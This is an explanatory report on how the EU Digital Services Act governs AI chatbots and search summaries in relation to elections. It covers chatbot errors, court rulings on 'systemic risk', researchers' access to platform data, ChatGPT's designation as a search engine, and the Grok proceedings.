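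Several participants asked, more practically, whether the company had neglected a simple and fairly uncontroversial fix. They often found such neglect clearer evidence of a failure under the DSA than any judgement about whether the risk was "systemic enough". Microsoft, for example, more than doubled Copilot's blocking rate within weeks, so it evidently could have done more before August.

Marsh concluded that defining "systemic" was less pressing than practical problems, above all the lack of information about what companies had already assessed. Researchers can work without a shared definition because they do not decide cases, but if the Commission fined Microsoft over Copilot, it would have to defend its reading of the term in court.

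### The Amazon judgment

The first substantial guidance from a court came in a case brought by Amazon, which had asked the EU's General Court to annul the designation of its online store as a very large online platform. The court dismissed the action on 19 November 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025). AFP's *EU court confirms Amazon subject to bloc's digital rules* (2025) reported that Amazon intended to appeal.

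Amazon had borrowed the meaning of "systemic" from banking, where the failure of one institution can bring down others connected to it. It argued that online marketplaces could not create systemic risks because they do not depend on one another in this way. The court disagreed and, as Palumbo explains in *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, looked at the reach of a risk rather than its origin. Systemic risks are risks to society as a whole that "could affect a significant part of the population of the European Union", and they differ from other risks in their scale and impact.

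The word "could" supports the view that proof of a changed election is not required. In *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, Stanescu (2026) disputes Palumbo's view that the judgment breaks with financial regulation, but agrees that scale is now decisive. Stanescu also stresses that the duties the court upheld are preventive, since companies must identify and reduce risks before harm occurs. The two lawyers disagree about whether Article 34's list of risks is complete, but this makes no difference for chatbots and elections, because elections are on the list.

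The emphasis on scale makes it harder to treat risks to regional elections as systemic. Brandenburg has about 2.5 million inhabitants, well under 1% of the EU's population. A chatbot's errors in a German state election might never count as systemic if a regulator looked at each election separately, but they easily could if it looked at the same weakness across every election in which Europeans use the chatbot. Palumbo reads the judgment as leaving room for risks that reach users in only one country. The court did not say how many people a particular risk must affect, because it was deciding whether the law could impose these duties on Amazon, not whether a company had carried them out.

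### Overblown fears and individual errors

In their 2024 guide *10 Questions about AI and elections*, Helming and Marsh called the hype about AI and elections "somewhat overblown". They saw very little evidence that manipulated content, AI-generated or not, had changed an election result, and they thought deepfakes got too much attention.

None of this contradicts the argument that companies must assess election risks, because a risk can be worth assessing even if the harm is unlikely. Their remark that chatbot errors affect individual users more than whole electorates is harder to reconcile with the Amazon judgment, which made effects on a large part of the population the test for a systemic risk.

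One way to reconcile them is to separate the outcome of an election from the process. A voter who misses the election because a chatbot gave the wrong date is harmed whoever wins, and so is a candidate about whom a chatbot invents a scandal. Enough such cases would harm the electoral process even if their effects on the vote count cancelled out. The argument then depends on numbers, and the numbers for 2024 were small. AlgorithmWatch reported Microsoft data showing that Copilot received a few thousand queries that were probably about the elections in the four days around each one. If there were 3,000 queries and 10% of the answers were wrong, voters in one state would have received about 195 false answers at August's blocking rate and 60 at the later one. This is only an illustration, because voters ask different questions from researchers and some may just have wanted the results.

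So few errors in a single state are hard to call systemic on their own. The case for a systemic risk rests on the many elections in which the same product could fail, and on growing use. Election Analysis' *From chatbots to the ballotbox* cites a study in which 13% of eligible voters reported using conversational AI to find information relevant to their vote. The two positions are therefore compatible if Marsh is claiming that companies must investigate a foreseeable risk and fix what is easy to fix, but they would conflict if he were claiming that chatbots had already damaged elections on a large scale.

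Simon and Altay go further than Helming and Marsh and argue that researchers, journalists and politicians have overestimated generative AI's effect on election results in general. They draw on decades of research into persuasion, including an analysis of 40 field experiments in the United States, which found that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on whom people chose in general elections. Voters have party loyalties, often from early in life, and they treat new claims with suspicion.

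Simon and Altay accept that chatbots' answers are often wrong but expect limited damage. They argue that friends and colleagues also get things wrong, and people cope without changing their politics. Most voters also come across other information. Companies can also design chatbots to avoid the problem, for instance by giving a fixed answer when users ask when election day is.

This is a strong reply to the fear that chatbots will decide elections, but a weaker reply to Marsh. Party loyalty may protect voters from a false story about a favourite politician, but not from a wrong polling date. It also helps least with new parties and unknown candidates, where the 2024 tests found some of the worst fabrications. A chatbot can repeat a mistake to everyone who asks, so the mistake can reach more people than a friend's would. A fixed answer about election day is the kind of measure that Article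 35 is meant to produce.

Simon and Altay also leave open whether chatbots will crowd out better sources. Someone who asks Copilot instead of reading a newspaper may get a correct answer but miss everything else the newspaper would have told them. They think this could harm democratic life in the long run, but say nobody has yet shown it empirically.

More recent research on persuasion has produced mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute ran tests in short sessions, in one country and during one election, and concluded that fears about chatbots' effect on politics "may be somewhat exaggerated". DIW Berlin, an economic research institute, cites an experiment with almost 77,000 people in which conversations with chatbots shifted political attitudes, and answers with more information were not necessarily more accurate. Neither result shows how often ordinary wrong answers mislead voters.

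### Two tracks

Experts are divided and there is no numerical threshold, but the Commission still has to judge the risk assessments that companies submit. In *A Dual Track Approach to Systemic Risks* (2025), Marsh and Michele Loi, a research scientist who worked with him on AlgorithmWatch's systemic risk project, propose using the term "systemic risk" in two ways. In research, they want authorities to interpret it broadly, especially when scientists apply for data or funding. In compliance, they want a clearer and more transparent procedure for deciding whether a company's assessment is good enough.

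A public collection of research would link the two. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (the Commission's technical unit) and the European Board for Digital Services would gather studies and assess their quality. Companies could choose their own methods, but would have to justify them against the alternatives in the collection. Outsiders could use the collection to challenge a company's conclusions.

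In Copilot's case, one team on the research track might send thousands of German questions to the public chatbot, another might interview first-time voters, and a third might study how often people click on the links. None would first have to prove that Copilot had changed an election. If Microsoft then submitted an assessment based on 200 English questions about voting procedures, with an error rate of 3%, the Commission could ask on the compliance track why it had left out German and questions about candidates, since published studies had found problems with both. Microsoft could defend its choice or run more tests, but it could not simply declare 3% acceptable.

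The proposal avoids a weakness of a single accuracy target, which a company could meet by blocking every difficult question. It also partly makes up for the lack of an accuracy standard in the Commission's 2024 guidelines. However, it shifts much of the dispute to how officials decide which studies are good, because a company that loses under one collection of research will question how they assembled it. Someone must also still decide how many wrong answers are too many.

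Participants at a March 2025 workshop in Amsterdam discussed a stricter version, with fixed benchmarks for companies' risk assessments. Jóźwiak, in *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework*, reports that some wondered how anyone could turn such broad risks into benchmarks, and whether narrowing the term "systemic risk" so early would limit the DSA. Many preferred to keep the definition open. Marsh and Loi also worry about fixed metrics, so they would standardise the procedure and let each company choose its method.

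The Board had a chance to start such a collection in its first annual report on systemic risks. The Board and the Commission had invited a submission from Marsh (2025), *Risks come not just from technology*, in which he argued that risks also arise from companies' attitudes and from the lack of transparency around enforcement. Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, found the finished report largely descriptive and concluded that it failed to deliver the DSA's risk-based approach. The Commission could not judge from a list of what companies say they do whether 200 English questions are enough.

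## AI answers in Google Search, the designation of ChatGPT and access to data, 2025 and 2026

Up to 2024, AlgorithmWatch had tested chatbots that people chose to open. In 2025 Google began showing many European users AI Overviews by default. These are short AI-written answers above its search results. In April that year, in the submission to the Commission on systemic risks, Marsh wrote that companies were increasingly building language models into search engines as "AI generated summaries", and urged officials to consider how the DSA could deal with them.

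Marsh asked them to consider risks from "normal use" as well as from malicious actors. For example, someone might ask a search engine who governs Germany and get the wrong name, even though nobody tried to deceive them. Labelling deepfakes or removing fake accounts would not prevent this.

Testing the product on ordinary questions might help, but AlgorithmWatch had met "substantial barriers to access to realistic data at scale from chatbots". Researchers can collect plenty of answers through a developer interface, but these may differ from the ones the public sees. Typing questions into the public chatbot yields far fewer answers. Neither method shows what voters ask, whereas the companies' own records could show both the real questions and the real answers.

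Marsh also worried that some large services seemed, from conversations with their representatives, increasingly unwilling to go beyond what they regarded as basic compliance, or even to comply at all. Marsh thought more guidance from the Commission might help, but companies could also treat it as a "bare minimum". Marsh repeated the 2024 warning about too much research on prominent subjects, such as social media during elections. AlgorithmWatch's next large case was about newspapers.

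### AI Overviews and the press

In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch joined media groups in complaining to the Federal Network Agency, Germany's Digital Services Coordinator, about Google's AI Overviews. Supporters of the complaint included the German Journalists' Association and associations of newspaper publishers and local media, according to heise online's *AI summaries*. They argued that Google's use of AI answers in search broke key provisions of the DSA, as Brooker (2025) reported in *German media groups file complaint against Google AI Overviews*.

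Their concern was media pluralism. A user who gets an answer at the top of the page has less reason to click on the links below it. Newspapers and expert organisations then lose visitors and the income that pays for reporting. Article 34 lists this kind of harm under fundamental rights, separately from elections.

AI Overviews can still affect voters, most directly by being wrong. AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* describes searches about the German government in September 2025. Several AI Overviews named Olaf Scholz as chancellor, although Friedrich Merz had replaced him in May.

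The other effect is slower: if a local paper in Brandenburg closes, voters lose reporting on their candidates. Chatbots, which already did badly on little-known candidates in the 2024 tests, would also have fewer reliable pages to summarise. This is plausible but harder to prove, because newspapers were losing readers and advertising long before AI Overviews. Publishers also have money at stake, and heise online disclosed that its own publisher belonged to associations supporting the complaint.

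Google said it did not show AI Overviews for news or political topics. AlgorithmWatch had easily found some in September, but they had become less common by late October. AlgorithmWatch suggested that Google might have changed the product in response to the complaint or for another reason. Outsiders could not tell which, just as they could not tell what had caused Copilot's new election block in 2024.

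AlgorithmWatch also wrote that "whether and how" Google had assessed the risks before launch remained a mystery. The Commission had already answered the "whether" in August, when it said that Google had submitted a special risk assessment before the EU launch, as Ferrari (2025) reported in *Google's AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU's DSA*. Google had therefore taken the formal step that Article 34 requires before a major new function. But the public could not read the assessment, so nobody outside Google and the Commission knew whether it dealt with false answers about the government or lost visits to newspapers. Marsh was more careful in AlgorithmWatch's press release, where he acknowledged that Google claimed to have done the assessments but objected that "the details are mysterious".

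Italy's regulator referred a similar complaint to the Commission, according to a commentator's post, *Google's AI Overview DSA Liability*. A national coordinator can do this only if it has reason to suspect a systemic infringement. In July 2026, Germany's media authorities concluded that AI search summaries and chatbot answers count as media content under national law, as PYMNTS reported in *German Media Regulator Brings Google AI Overviews Under National Media Law* (2026). That decision fits the earlier argument that companies are responsible for what their own chatbots write.

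### Three requests for data

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. Under paragraph 12, they can ask a designated service for data that is already public, such as posts on a particular topic. Under paragraph 4, they can apply for internal data to study a systemic risk, but must first pass a vetting procedure. They can apply through the coordinator in their own country, which makes an initial check. The coordinator in the country where the company has its EU base, which for Google is Ireland, then decides. The company can object that the data would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but must then propose another way to provide what the researcher needs.

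AlgorithmWatch first tried the second route on 17 February 2024, the day it was supposed to open, to request data on how people used chatbots before the European Parliament election. However, the Commission had not yet adopted the detailed rules, and the procedure took effect only 20 months later, long after the vote.

When the data access rules finally applied in the last week of October 2025, AlgorithmWatch sent the German coordinator a request about AI Overviews. It wanted to know how many people still visited websites after a search and how many stayed on Google and read the summary. Marsh welcomed the new right to request data because companies had "continually asked us to trust that they have good data on risk assessments", and researchers might now see that data themselves.

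Researchers could use the figures to test the claim about lost traffic, but a fall in clicks would not by itself show harm. Someone who wants to know when the polls close may get the right time from an AI Overview and have no need for a newspaper. Researchers would have to compare similar searches with and without a summary to isolate its effect on clicks. To learn anything about elections, they would also need the figures broken down by subject and date, and would have to check separately whether the summaries were correct.

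Earlier that month, AlgorithmWatch had used the first route in a joint request with the Mozilla Foundation and other researchers for regular lists of the 1,000 most-viewed public posts in each member state. Such lists would help researchers assess scale, which the Amazon judgment made so important. Researchers who find a fake recording of a candidate by searching often can't tell whether 300 people have seen it or three million. LinkedIn, YouTube, Meta and X refused the request, and TikTok refused after considering it, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Tell YouTube, TikTok, Meta, LinkedIn and X*.

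Marsh described both October requests in *Two Stories of DSA Data (Non)-Access from an NGO perspective*, a 2026 article for the DSA Observatory research project at the University of Amsterdam. Marsh wrote that burdens, some of them surprising, had turned attempts at research into "full-time fights about compliance".

Brandstätter reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) that, according to a Commission official, researchers had filed almost 50 requests for internal data by May 2026 and none had yet obtained access. AlgorithmWatch's AI Overviews request had therefore produced no data after nearly seven months. The official said the process was improving as guidance and peer support developed. In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi described the rejection of their request for TikTok data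 about the Romanian election so that later applicants could learn from it.

New procedures often start slowly, and a coordinator has good reason to check who will handle sensitive data, but delay matters more for elections than for most subjects. A team that applies for data in January to study an April vote and gets it in November can help with the next election, but the company may have replaced the product by then.

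The Commission can act when companies obstruct researchers. It fined X in December 2025 partly because X had hindered access to public data. That decision concerns the first route and does not settle whether a company must hand over a ready-made list of its most-viewed posts.

### The companies' own risk reports

Without internal data, researchers have to rely heavily on the risk assessments that companies publish. AlgorithmWatch's *Happy Birthday, Digital Services Act!* called the first round out of date and thin. Publication is slow under the DSA because an independent auditor first examines each company's work, and the company then has three months to publish its assessment and the audit. The assessments that companies gave the Commission in August 2023 became public only in November 2024.

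Chatbots change faster than these assessments are published. Microsoft had already added Copilot's block on election questions by the time outsiders could read its summer 2023 assessment of Bing. Google's first assessments predated the European launch of AI Overviews, so they could not show how the company had judged the finished product.

The second round brought little progress on elections, according to a review by the civil rights network Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy. A company can meet the duty to publish by describing its policies at length, without disclosing the questions it tested or the error rate it found.

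### Whether ChatGPT is a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first stand-alone chatbot subject to the Digital Services Act's strictest duties. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Search Engine Journal reported that this figure covers the search feature over the six months to 31 March 2026. It was three and a half times the threshold for designation and about a third higher than the 120.4 million OpenAI had disclosed the previous October.

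The Commission could have based its decision on user numbers alone if ChatGPT had obviously been a search engine. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told members of the European Parliament in February that the Commission aimed to finish in the first quarter, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, but it took five months longer.

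The legal difficulty lies in the definition of a search engine in Article 3(j) of the DSA, which Pinsent Masons quotes in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Under this definition, a search engine is an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites by entering a query on any subject as a keyword, spoken request, phrase or other input. The service must return results "in any format" in which users can find information related to the query.

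Before the Commission decided, Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for designation on a functional reading, which looks at what the service does for its users. People type a question into ChatGPT, the system can search the web, and they get information back. The words "any format" seem broad enough to cover a written paragraph as well as a list of links. The Commission gave a similar reason, which EMARKETER's *ChatGPT earns search engine designation in the EU* paraphrases as ChatGPT's ability to respond to users' questions, including by searching the web.

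There are two main arguments against designating ChatGPT as a search engine. An intermediary normally carries, stores or points to information that other people supply, but ChatGPT composes its own text. It also does many things unrelated to searching websites, such as drafting letters and correcting computer code. Katrin Weller, a social scientist at the German research institute GESIS, discussed the designation in a September keynote. In his summary, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, Axel Bruns (2026) called the search engine label odd and noted that the DSA has no separate category for very large AI services.

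The functional reading is the better one, at least when ChatGPT searches the web. If a service stopped counting as a search engine because it wrote answers, Google could escape the search engine rules by replacing its links with AI Overviews. In 2024 the Commission treated Copilot's written answers as part of Bing, and a voter who asks ChatGPT a question is looking for the same information as one who asks Copilot.

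The argument is weaker when ChatGPT answers from its training data alone. Before the designation, Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* raised the question of whether the search function was a separate service. OpenAI might argue that its duties cover only that function. That would be strange for elections, because an answer written without a search is more likely to name last year's candidate. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a whole, and Article 34 covers a service's "related systems". OpenAI would therefore be unwise to leave such answers out of its risk assessment, though a court may eventually have to decide whether it must include them.

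Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the open questions to be answered only as the Commission begins to supervise the service. AlgorithmWatch does not appear to have commented on the designation, which partly meets Marsh's April 2025 request that regulators consider how the DSA could cover language models.

### What changes in January 2027

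The strictest duties did not yet apply to ChatGPT in early December 2026. OpenAI had four months from notification to comply, until January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Some reports put the deadline at the end of November or December instead. OpenAI said it was preparing to meet the requirements (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026).

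Until the deadline, OpenAI does not have to:

- assess ChatGPT's systemic risks, including those to elections, or take measures against them under Articles 34 and 35;
- submit to the yearly independent audit;
- give vetted researchers internal data under Article 40;
- meet the extra transparency rules on advertising and algorithms.

OpenAI's first assessment will fall about three months before France is due to elect a president in April 2027. That is within the lead time the Commission's 2024 guidelines advise. If OpenAI starts before the legal deadline, it will have time to test ChatGPT in French on voting rules and candidates and to fix any problems it finds.

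The public will probably wait much longer to see what OpenAI found. The first designated services published their assessments about 19 months after designation. On the same schedule, ChatGPT's assessment would appear in spring 2028, a year after the French election.

From January, researchers will be able to request the kind of chatbot data AlgorithmWatch wanted in February 2024, such as how many people ask ChatGPT about an election and what answers they get. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán is the national coordinator for ChatGPT, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), so it would decide on the requests. Given the record up to May 2026, few researchers can expect to have the data by April.

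### The gap between two laws

R. Buse Çetin and Natalia Stanusch of AI Forensics welcomed the designation but argue in *Closing the accountability gap for AI Search*, also published by the DSA Observatory, that it leaves regulators short of information. The DSA covers ChatGPT as a service, while the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, covers the underlying models and requires their makers to keep technical documentation. They argue that regulators cannot judge whether a safeguard is adequate unless companies are required to connect information about the service with the documentation on its models.

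If ChatGPT regularly invented scandals about local candidates, the cause might be the model's training, the way the system picks web pages, or a filter that covers famous politicians but not obscure ones. OpenAI could report under the DSA that it had improved the filter. An official who had also seen the model's test results might notice that the underlying fault remained, and that other companies' products using the same model would have it too. AlgorithmWatch found this pattern with Gemini in 2024.

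Çetin and Stanusch propose three changes under existing powers. Companies would have to include their AI Act documentation in DSA risk assessments, and the authorities responsible for the two laws would review it together. Regulators would also treat design choices made before a product's release as part of content moderation.

The AI Act makes coordination more important. Under one of its recitals, if a company builds a model into a designated service, regulators should generally presume that the company has met the corresponding AI Act duties through the DSA's risk framework, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. A thin DSA assessment could therefore weaken scrutiny under both laws.

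Even without the proposed changes, the Commission can demand internal documents, as it did from Microsoft in 2024, and require a company to explain its algorithms. But officials first need to know what to ask for, and they would learn this earlier from routine documentation.

### Grok and the Commission's priorities

Like AI Overviews, X's chatbot Grok is an AI system built into a designated service. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X under the DSA on 26 January 2026, after people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children. It is investigating whether X met its duty to assess and reduce the risks before introducing Grok's functions in the EU. AlgorithmWatch had invoked the same duty over AI Overviews.

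In the Grok case, the Commission named the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to physical and mental well-being, but not risks to elections. Elections are part of its older case against X, opened in December 2023. In January the Commission widened that case to cover the systems that determine which posts people see, including X's planned switch to one based on Grok.

By the end of August 2026, the Commission had fined three companies a total of about €870 million under the DSA, according to Euronews. None of the fines was for failing to protect an election. The Commission fined AliExpress €550 million and Temu €200 million, both over illegal goods, and X €120 million over content moderation and transparency.
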